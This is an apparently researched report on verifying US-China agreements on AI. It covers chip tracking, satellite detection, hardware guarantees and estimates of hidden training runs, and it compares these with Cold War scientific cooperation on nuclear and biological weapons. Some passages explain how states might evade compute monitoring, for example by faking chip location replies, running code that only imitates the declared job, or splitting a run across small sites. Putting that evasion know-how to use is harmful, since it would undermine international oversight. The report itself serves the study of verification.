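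Chips already in use are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The group identified the buildings housing just 15% of them, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Sales records also miss smuggled chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

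Satellites can find large AI data centres because AI chips give off so much heat. A site with 10,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in a set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single small test, and intelligence agencies may do better. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of a known site. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

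Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, which use nearly the same amount of power day and night. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do too, so monitors would have to visit some of these sites to rule them out. Foreign monitors would also need local utilities to share their records.

Inspectors could settle most doubts about a suspicious building by going inside. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this needs no new technology. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. But inspections are intrusive, and equal inspection rights would expose far more of the United States' computing capacity than China's. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell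 and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

A less intrusive option is to have chips report roughly where they are. Servers in known places send a chip a message and time its reply. If the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip can be at most about 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think the US government, exporters or accredited auditors could, within about a year, introduce checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They designed these checks to enforce American export controls, but think some could also help to monitor an international agreement.

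### Checking what the chips compute

Once monitors know where the chips are, they could check what the chips are used for. The operator would keep a log of what each chip did. Monitors would rerun parts of some logged jobs on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. They would then add up the chip-hours used by the verified jobs. The site would pass if the hours left unaccounted for were too few for a forbidden training run.

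Small gaps in monitoring matter at large sites. If monitors could account for 98% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the unexplained 2% would equal the work of 2,000 chips running all year, which is enough to train a substantial model.

Power meters and other sensors could show whether the logged jobs add up to the work the chips did. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, so monitors could compare it with the declared job. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add both kinds of device to existing data centres. Neither is ready to withstand a determined government, which might write code that only looks like the declared job or tamper with the equipment. The two countries would also need a secure computing centre where they could rerun each other's jobs without stealing the code, and they have not built one.

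Security features inside the chips could provide the most precise evidence, because they would record what the chips ran. Many AI chips already have simple versions of these features, which companies use to protect their customers' data, but less secure chips might need replacing. A government that relied on these features would also have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt records from an American chip.

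One proposal is a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG. Engineers would put a secure processor next to each AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions for monitoring known sites as unfinished.

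A cruder method would limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside the group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry written answers to users' questions, but not the much larger updates that chips normally exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. New training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective.

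Monitors may also want to test a finished model, for example to see whether it can help design a biological weapon. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode that could run a test without showing the model to the testers or the test to the model's owner. The monitors would still need proof that the model tested is the one the owner actually uses. They would also need tests that measure danger reliably, and Scher and Thiergart considered the science of such tests to be at an early stage.

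### Asking the people who know

A secret AI project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews simple enough to start without new technology. Both have precedents in other treaties. Their reliability is uncertain because a government can choose loyal staff, tell each of them very little and punish anyone who talks. Interviewers could look for inconsistencies between accounts, but a well-prepared group might not reveal any.

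Intelligence agencies can already recruit informants and intercept messages without an agreement, so their work is the most available of the six layers, but it is also the most hostile. An agency may be unable to share its evidence without exposing its source, so an accused government can dismiss the charge as fabricated.

Official declarations are easier to share but prove little by themselves. In a brief on verifying advanced AI, the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks (United Nations, 2025).

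| Method | What it can detect | How intrusive? | Ready in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply-chain records | Who bought chips, and large quantities that are missing | Moderate | Yes, with gaps |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Low | Yes, above about 10 MW |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Moderate | Yes, as supporting evidence |
| Inspections and cameras | The number of chips at a site, and any removals | High | Yes, if governments allow them |
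| Location checks by chips | Chips moved to another region | Low | Simple versions need about a year |
| Power sensors and rerunning of jobs | False or missing entries in a site's log | High | No, needs development |
| Network taps | Work that differs from the declared job | High | No, needs development |
| Security features in chips, including FlexHEGs | What each chip runs | High, though they could keep the details secret | Only simple versions |
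| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Moderate to high | Yes, but reliability is unknown |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | High, and without consent | Yes, but reliability is unknown |
| An AI inspector that both sides trust | Complex properties of a model | Potentially low | Speculative |

### How large a training run could a state hide?

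The number of chips that a training run needs is

N = C ÷ (r × t)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, r is how many operations each chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ operations to train GPT-6 Astra, according to New York Times figures that Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) reports. Suppose a government wanted to do a run of that size in secret with Nvidia's GB200s, which are newer than the H100. A GB200 can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit arithmetic that developers now often use for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so half of that rate, 2.5 × 10¹⁵, is a reasonable assumption. A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so

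N = 10²⁷ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 51,000 chips

Nvidia sells these chips in cabinets of 72, and each cabinet draws about 130 kilowatts. The run would need about 710 cabinets and 93 megawatts, plus power for cooling. A slower run would need fewer chips, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

| Operations | Length of run | GB200 chips | Power before cooling | Could satellites find the site? |
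|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 90 days | 51,000 | 93 MW | Very probably |
| 10²⁷ | 270 days | 17,000 | 31 MW | Probably |
| 10²⁶ | 90 days | 5,100 | 9 MW | Uncertain |
| 10²⁶ | 270 days | 1,700 | 3 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ | 64 days | 72 | 0.13 MW | No |

The last column assumes the government does not try to hide the site. If it does, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not rule out a hidden site equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the rates used here, the 270-day run of 10²⁷ operations would need the equivalent of 43,000 H100s, so even this run might go unnoticed. The government would also have to get the chips undetected, which may be harder than hiding the building. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres.

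A training run of 10²⁶ operations can still produce a very capable model. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than that, and that many used considerably less. backslashN considers this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. A commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the most powerful ones may have used more.

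Satellites and chip records could give a government some confidence that its rival has no secret programme using far more computing power than any known one, but they could not rule out a smaller secret project using the best available methods.

### What monitoring of chips misses

Better algorithms make a small site more dangerous every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. If that continues, training a model equal to GPT-6 Astra will take about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations in one year's time and 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two. A secret project could train it over nine months with about 10 MW in the first case and 3 to 4 MW in the second.

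The leading laboratories would probably have advanced further by then. Computing for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a small secret site would usually be behind the leaders. It could overtake much larger sites only through a sudden breakthrough in methods, the kind of advance that outsiders would find hardest to see. Finding such a breakthrough takes many experiments, which can use much more computing than the final run. Epoch AI notes that a competitor that has learned what works can skip most of these experiments.

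Some researchers want to monitor the research itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most powerful models, so monitors could interview many of them. That would be very intrusive, and an interviewer might find it hard to tell forbidden research from ordinary computer science. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to monitor research, but acknowledges that governments could misuse these methods and that evaders could learn from work on them.

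Developers can also spread a training run over many small sites connected by the internet. Monitors who ignored sites with 5,000 chips might miss several that worked together as one large site. But if they monitored every small site, they would have to watch universities and ordinary businesses.

A limit on training would also not restrain the use of a model that already exists. A government could use it to find weaknesses in a rival's networks or to plan military operations without training another. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, inside one secure data centre and monitoring that centre closely. This cannot work for models whose developers have already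 published the weights.

Software in existing weapons is even harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas a targeting program may run on a few chips inside a missile. Technicians could install a new version overnight, and the missile would look the same. An inspector who read the code might learn how to defeat the weapon.

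### The "dead zone" and the AI cartel

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart. AI is also spread throughout the armed forces and the economy, so that access would expose many unrelated secrets. Nuclear technology has a much narrower range of uses, so inspectors who visit a nuclear power station learn little about the host's army or its other industries. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail even if relations between the great powers were good.

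One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s both countries' armed forces had put their missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while the civilian space programmes kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. These choices made it easier to tell missiles from space rockets, though neither government had made them to help the other's intelligence analysts.

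A "cartel" of leading states and companies would deliberately make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and require them to explain their decisions in a form people can check. Auditors would confirm that military systems had these features. Members would refuse to supply military AI to countries that did not adopt the same standards. Vaynman and Volpe think the United States and China could not do this alone, because other countries and private companies have too much influence over AI.

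Companies might join for commercial reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified goods, as they do for wood from well-managed forests. Companies also fear exclusion. American chemical manufacturers stood to lose up to $600 million a year if left outside the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules. Governments can also make membership cheaper, for example by using customs officers to enforce the rules, as they do against the trade in conflict diamonds.

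Under this plan, a watermark can show that a system is military, but a state that wanted to cheat would leave it off, so a system without one is not necessarily civilian. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would work only if cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage, being first to AGI did not let a state eliminate its adversaries, and the rules did not expose damaging company secrets. A government that expected AGI to be decisive would have a stronger motive both to cheat and to attack.

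Researchers who work on verification are more optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) conclude from deliberately pessimistic assumptions that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. They think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, given serious effort.

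The two sides disagree partly because they have different agreements in mind. Monitors enforcing a limit on the size of training runs do not have to separate military from civilian work, since the limit covers both. But they would not learn from this what either government does with its models, which is what concerns Vaynman and Volpe.

They also disagree about how much monitors would need to see. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes that governments agree on a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check, while keeping weights, training data and customer information secret. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in China, similarly argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that an event took place without revealing a model's weights or data. For example, a company might prove that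 it had run an agreed test without handing over the model. Such proofs would ease the trade-off between transparency and security at known sites, but they would not reveal undeclared chips.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun working together to study these methods. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, divide them into oversight by people, technical proofs and monitoring built into computing infrastructure. They conclude that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. But better tools might not be enough. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, argues that many people see an AI arms race as inevitable partly because reliable verification does not exist, but reports no consensus on how much such verification would change governments' decisions.

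### Rules of behaviour for military AI

Governments can agree on how a weapon should behave even if outsiders cannot inspect its software. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of CNAS, proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed ships and aircraft. It would be modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships and not to simulate attacks on them. Each side could check whether the other was following the rules by watching how its vehicles behaved.

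Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous vehicles, keeping them out of certain areas, committing to human control over nuclear launches, and being more open about how armed forces test AI. A government could describe its testing procedures without revealing how well a particular weapon performed. That might reassure a rival that the weapon was unlikely to malfunction and start a fight, but the rival could also conclude that the weapon would work well in a war.

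Governments have acted on parts of this list. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that calls for rigorous testing. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but China had not. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024. Washington and Beijing have not publicly agreed on any rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles. Their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, in place since 2014, rely heavily on crews talking to each other. The incident channel they promised in September 2026 would help them discuss a collision afterwards, but it does not include rules for programming drones to avoid one.

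### From disclosure to a treaty

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, or about seven GB200s, in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the council in charge of the agreement.

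Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for this, so they describe one possible path towards it:

1. The two leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and their governments begin to track chips and study verification methods.
2. The governments open secure channels between senior officials. Each year they confidentially tell each other about their most important AI systems, including what the systems can do and where the data centres are, but not the weights or algorithms. They also give notice of very large training runs.
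3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. They put the full agreement into effect with other countries.
5. Researchers use the pause to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds superintelligence once those problems are solved.

The American and Chinese promises of late 2026 include parts of the first two stages, mainly the incident channel, but no lists of data centres or notices of training runs. Such notices would resemble the advance warnings of military exercises under the Stockholm Document, and the two governments could exchange them without first agreeing on any limit. If one government had announced a large run, its rival would probably be less alarmed to see a new site in satellite images.

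The full agreement would require monitors to work extremely fast. They would begin monitoring all sites with the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days, and those above 100 within 100 days, while the smallest would take two years. The timetable is plausible for the largest sites, most of which outsiders could already locate. It is much less plausible for small ones, because a single cabinet of GB200s would be invisible to satellites and could exceed the limit on training in about two months.

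The danger of a strike would remain under the draft, which allows members to use force to stop a project aimed at superintelligence if diplomacy and sanctions fail. Its commentary mentions narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. Information from inspections could therefore help members choose targets. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

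Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option that they left out of the draft. Each country could install switches in the other's data centres to shut the centres down permanently. Either government could then stop a forbidden project without bombing it, but each would have to trust the other not to use the switches in an unrelated crisis.

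## What did scientists and businesspeople add during the Cold War?

During the Cold War, scientists corrected a few American fears about Soviet weapons projects and showed that governments could monitor some things that officials had called unverifiable. Businesspeople got remarkable access to Soviet leaders, but there is little sign that they changed what either side expected the other to do. Most of the best results came between 1986 and 1991, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the West to see more. On biological weapons, which the Soviet government wanted to hide, contact between scientists helped to spread a false story.

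### Pugwash and missile defence

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear war. It was the first of a long series of conferences, which shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with their main organiser, the physicist Joseph Rotblat. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Pugwash and similar networks influenced Soviet policy from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. He disputed a common view that these networks had negligible influence and that the Reagan administration deserved the credit for ending the Cold War.

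One of Evangelista's main examples is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which stopped either superpower from building a nationwide defence against missiles. In the early 1960s some American scientists had decided that such defences were dangerous. The cheapest way for a rival to overcome them was to build more missiles, which would speed up the arms race. Defences would also give an advantage to whoever struck first in a crisis, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop retaliation by a country that had already lost most of its missiles. He argued that the Americans persuaded Soviet colleagues at Pugwash, who then persuaded their own leaders.

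Rani checked each step of this argument in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*. The evidence that scientists persuaded other scientists is good. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, according to two Americans who met him both times. In between, he had attended extra informal meetings, which were possible only because Pugwash had already brought the two groups together.

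The evidence that Soviet scientists then persuaded Soviet leaders is much weaker. The scientists had the necessary connections, and the leaders followed their discussions, but almost no record survives of what the scientists told them. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected the argument against missile defence when the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him at a summit in New Jersey. Soviet officials later adopted the American reasoning, but they could have learned it from McNamara and his colleagues, or used it only to make the negotiations easier.

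Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Soviet leaders may already have concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up little by signing the treaty and would have done so without the scientists' warnings. Or they may still have had hopes for the technology, in which case the warnings were probably crucial.

Even if the second explanation is right, the scientists supplied an argument rather than information about what either government was building. Rani found no evidence that either government used Pugwash to tell the other about its plans for missile defence. The scientists may still have helped to restrict a weapon that made striking first more attractive, and such a restriction can do a good deal to reduce the fear of attack.

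### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, calling the offer propaganda and saying nobody could verify a halt. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thought private scientists could show that a halt was verifiable by placing seismometers around both countries' test sites.

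He presented the idea at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Within days, Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev, signed an agreement with the NRDC. In a January 2026 interview for the CNDSI Oral History Project, *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran recalls that Velikhov never obtained all the permissions he needed. Three American foundations soon promised half a million dollars each.

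Cochran returned to Moscow in early July with a team and 20 tons of equipment, but then learned that they could not go to the test site. He and Velikhov signed a memorandum stating that the project did not need to record nuclear tests, which satisfied the Soviet authorities. The team set up its first instruments about 180 kilometres from the site. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) nevertheless reported the first Western monitoring station "at a Soviet nuclear test site".

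Seismologists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California and the Soviet Academy ran three stations in Kazakhstan. They chose seismometers that could record high frequencies, which help distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and put the permanent ones in boreholes 100 metres deep to keep out surface noise. In 1987 they set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to measure how well the local rock carried vibrations. They did similar work in Nevada in 1988, after a dispute over visas. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, had insisted that the Soviet visitors first attend a presentation on the US government's preferred way of measuring nuclear tests.

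Their measurements mattered because the hard rock under the Kazakh site carries vibrations better than the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet bomb looks bigger on a distant seismometer than an American bomb of the same size. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) credit it with showing that these accusations were mistaken and with reviving stalled official talks. That is probably too generous, since the CIA had already adopted a method in early 1986 that lowered its estimates of the size of Soviet tests.

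The political effect in Washington is clearer. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026) that the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic impact on the House. All three took part in these projects, so they are well informed but not neutral. Congress did not force a halt to testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

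Government laboratories took the next step in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet weapons scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and calculated the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new rules for checking the 150-kiloton limit, and the treaty that set the limit came into force, 16 years after they signed it.

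### A radar, a laser and a warhead

The visits that most directly addressed American fears were almost a by-product of the seismic project. In September 1987 Velikhov took three members of Congress, their staff, two journalists and Cochran's group to an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, and this one was far inland. The Pentagon suspected it was meant to guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defence, which would have made a Soviet first strike more tempting.

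The visitors worked out the radar's wavelength from the distance between its receivers. The wavelength was too long for guiding interceptors, and the building had no protection against nearby nuclear explosions. They concluded that it was an early-warning radar in the wrong place. The US government was therefore right about the violation but probably wrong about the radar's purpose. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and his government began to tear the radar down.

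In July 1989 Velikhov took another group to a laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. A Pentagon publication had described the site as part of a secret Soviet counterpart to Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence. The visitors found only weak lasers. The operators said they had failed even to detect light reflected from a satellite fitted with a special mirror. This was good evidence about the one building they visited, but they could not rule out stronger lasers elsewhere.

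Just before this visit, scientists from both countries had tested ways of detecting a nuclear warhead on a ship. American negotiators had refused to discuss limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, arguing that nobody could tell them from conventional ones without intrusive inspections. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy provided the cruiser *Slava* for the tests, anchored off Yalta with one nuclear missile aboard. Cochran (2011) writes in *The Black Sea Experiment* that Gorbachev had ordered the navy to make the warhead available over the objections of Yuli Khariton, the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory.

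Cochran and four other American scientists put a germanium detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead, to measure its gamma rays. The Soviet hosts allowed them ten minutes, and a KGB officer watched them to enforce the limit. They collected data for about 24 minutes by adding periods for "setup" and calibration. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (1990), Fetter, Cochran and colleagues reported that they had identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and estimated that the detector could probably have done so from 4 metres away.

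A Soviet team did better, detecting the warhead's plutonium from about 70 metres with neutron detectors on helicopters flown past the ship. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes the equipment as part of a working naval system called "Sovietnik". Soviet scientists later told Cochran that the navy had used it to spy on American warships. Two other Soviet instruments failed to detect the warhead, and both teams agreed that shielding could defeat these kinds of detectors.

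The Americans believed that such a short measurement would not reveal the warhead's design, but Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California compared the published gamma-ray measurements with those expected from American warheads and worked out the Soviet warhead's general type. Cochran thinks this did not harm Soviet security, but the brief, friendly inspection had revealed more than the inspectors expected.

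Soon afterwards Cochran told Colin Powell, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the Soviet Union seemed ready to take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships if the United States did too. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it. Yet in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced almost exactly this step without asking for verification, and Gorbachev did the same a week later. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet weapons, which explains his decision better than the experiment does.

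### From workshops to weapons laboratories

As the Soviet Union collapsed, both governments worried less about a deliberate attack and more about stolen warheads and unpaid nuclear scientists. Informal talks soon turned to these problems. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, that Moscow dilute uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Mikhailov liked the idea, and between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from roughly 20,000 warheads. The fuel met about half the needs of American nuclear power stations.

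The weapons laboratories also began to work together directly. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos in New Mexico, tells the story in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a collection of accounts from both countries. American and Soviet weapons scientists had got to know each other during the Joint Verification Experiment. In February 1992 the heads of the two main Russian weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore. The American directors then visited the Russian laboratories, in cities that had not appeared on public maps.

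The American and Russian laboratories started with basic science. In 1993 teams from Los Alamos and Arzamas-16, the older Russian laboratory, used explosives to compress magnetic fields to enormous strengths. From 1994 the laboratories also worked on protecting plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Technicians installed cameras, seals and radiation detectors at doors, and set up computerised records of how much material each building held. The US Department of Energy later merged this work with its official programme. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement that let the laboratories share information on keeping warheads safe.

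This cooperation gave Americans an unusually close view of Russia's nuclear complex and almost certainly made theft less likely. It does not show that scientists can calm a fear of attack, because that fear had already faded when the programme began. The cooperation suffered as relations worsened, and Russia ended most of it in late 2014, after annexing Crimea.

| Project | Who took part | What they examined | Official step that followed | Link between the two |
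|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations, 1986–88 | NRDC, Scripps, Soviet Academy | How rock near the test sites carries vibrations | House vote to limit tests, 1986 | Fairly strong |
| Krasnoyarsk visit, 1987 | Velikhov, NRDC, members of Congress, journalists | The radar's wavelength and construction | Soviet admission in 1989, then demolition | Plausible |
| Black Sea experiment, 1989 | NRDC's team, Soviet institutes and navy | Radiation from one warhead | Naval weapons taken ashore from 1991, unverified | Weak |
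| Warhead workshops, 1990–93 | NRDC, Federation of American Scientists, Soviet and Russian experts and officials | Disposal of material from warheads | Uranium purchase agreement, 1993 | Strong |
| Laboratory programme, from 1992 | American and Russian weapons laboratories | Physics, then protection of nuclear material | Larger official programme | Strong |

### Businesspeople

Pugwash owed its early success to Cyrus Eaton, a steel and railway magnate from Cleveland, though the scientists came to regret his involvement. Eaton, who was born in the village of Pugwash, paid for the first two conferences and another in 1959. His staff typed up papers through the night, and a conference that the scientists organised without them went badly. But Eaton also told the press how friendly he thought the Soviet Union was, and reporters treated his opinions as those of the conferences. In October 1960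 three leading American members publicly cut their ties with him (Sachse 2020, *Patronage Impossible*).

Eaton exchanged letters with Khrushchev and met him several times. When Khrushchev praised the scientists' work in 1958, Eaton called this full evidence that Russia wished to compromise. Sachse thinks Khrushchev found an American capitalist useful for dispelling the suspicion that Pugwash was a communist front. Zaidi, in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, considers Eaton genuinely committed to peace. He may well have been, but there is no sign that what he told American officials made them less afraid of the Soviet Union.

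The Dartmouth Conferences, which brought together prominent American and Soviet citizens, had a better claim to influence. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, started them in 1960 with President Eisenhower's encouragement. Through contacts he made at the third conference, held during the Cuban missile crisis, Cousins became a messenger between leaders. In April 1963 he visited Khrushchev, who believed the Americans had gone back on an offer to accept only three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban. At President Kennedy's request, Cousins assured Khrushchev that this was an honest misunderstanding and that Kennedy still wanted a treaty. Khrushchev had reason to listen because Cousins spoke for the president. That August, the two countries and Britain signed a ban on tests above ground and under water. The historian Allen Pietrobon argues that Cousins helped bring about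 the breakthrough.

David Rockefeller, who ran Chase Manhattan Bank, attended Dartmouth meetings from the 1960s and helped lead their discussions of trade. In 1964, while in the Soviet Union for one of the meetings, he argued with Khrushchev for more than two hours. Khrushchev lost power three months later. Chase opened an office in Moscow in 1973. Rockefeller had access to Soviet leaders, but nothing in the public record links that access to a change in how much either government feared attack.

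Armand Hammer, the head of Occidental Petroleum, met Lenin in 1921 and Gorbachev in 1985. He negotiated a huge exchange of fertiliser chemicals in the 1970s and carried messages, perhaps without being asked. American officials had good reason to discount his reassurances because he profited from better relations. The journalist Edward Jay Epstein later used Soviet archives to show that Hammer had also moved money for Moscow in the 1920s.

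The US-USSR Trade and Economic Council gave such contacts an official setting. The two governments agreed to create it in 1973, and American executives and Soviet trade officials led it together. The first American co-chairman was Donald Kendall of PepsiCo. The council helped companies find customers and lobbied for trade, but with limited success. Congress soon tied normal trade terms to Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union, and Moscow cancelled a trade agreement in response. Since the council could not protect the trade it lobbied for, it was unlikely to influence nuclear planning.

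### The programme behind the Academy

The Soviet Union began to expand its biological weapons programme shortly after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that made some medicines and vaccines as a cover. One of the programme's chief promoters was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a distinguished biochemist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. So the Academy that welcomed American seismologists in 1986 was also helping to hide one of the largest secret weapons programmes of the century, which employed perhaps 60,000 people at its peak. Most of the Academy's members probably knew nothing about it.

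In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat sold on the black market. American intelligence agencies suspected a laboratory accident, but several outside scientists found the Soviet explanation believable. They included Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up American biological weapons.

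Meselson discussed the outbreak with Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986. Two years later he helped arrange for three Soviet medical experts to present the meat story to scientific audiences in the United States, where many listeners found it persuasive. As real experts, the visitors could describe the disease in convincing detail. One of them, Pyotr Burgasov, had worked in the Soviet military's biological programme.

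The truth came out only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In June 1992 Meselson led a team to the city, where two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. The damage was in the victims' chests, which meant they had breathed in the spores. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin interviewed families to find out where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. The team plotted the results and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from the laboratory. Animals had died in villages along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April.

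Meselson deserves credit for disproving a story he had once thought plausible. In the 1980s he heard from experts whom the Soviet government had approved. His 1992 investigation differed mainly because he could talk to bereaved families and examine tissue that the KGB had failed to confiscate.

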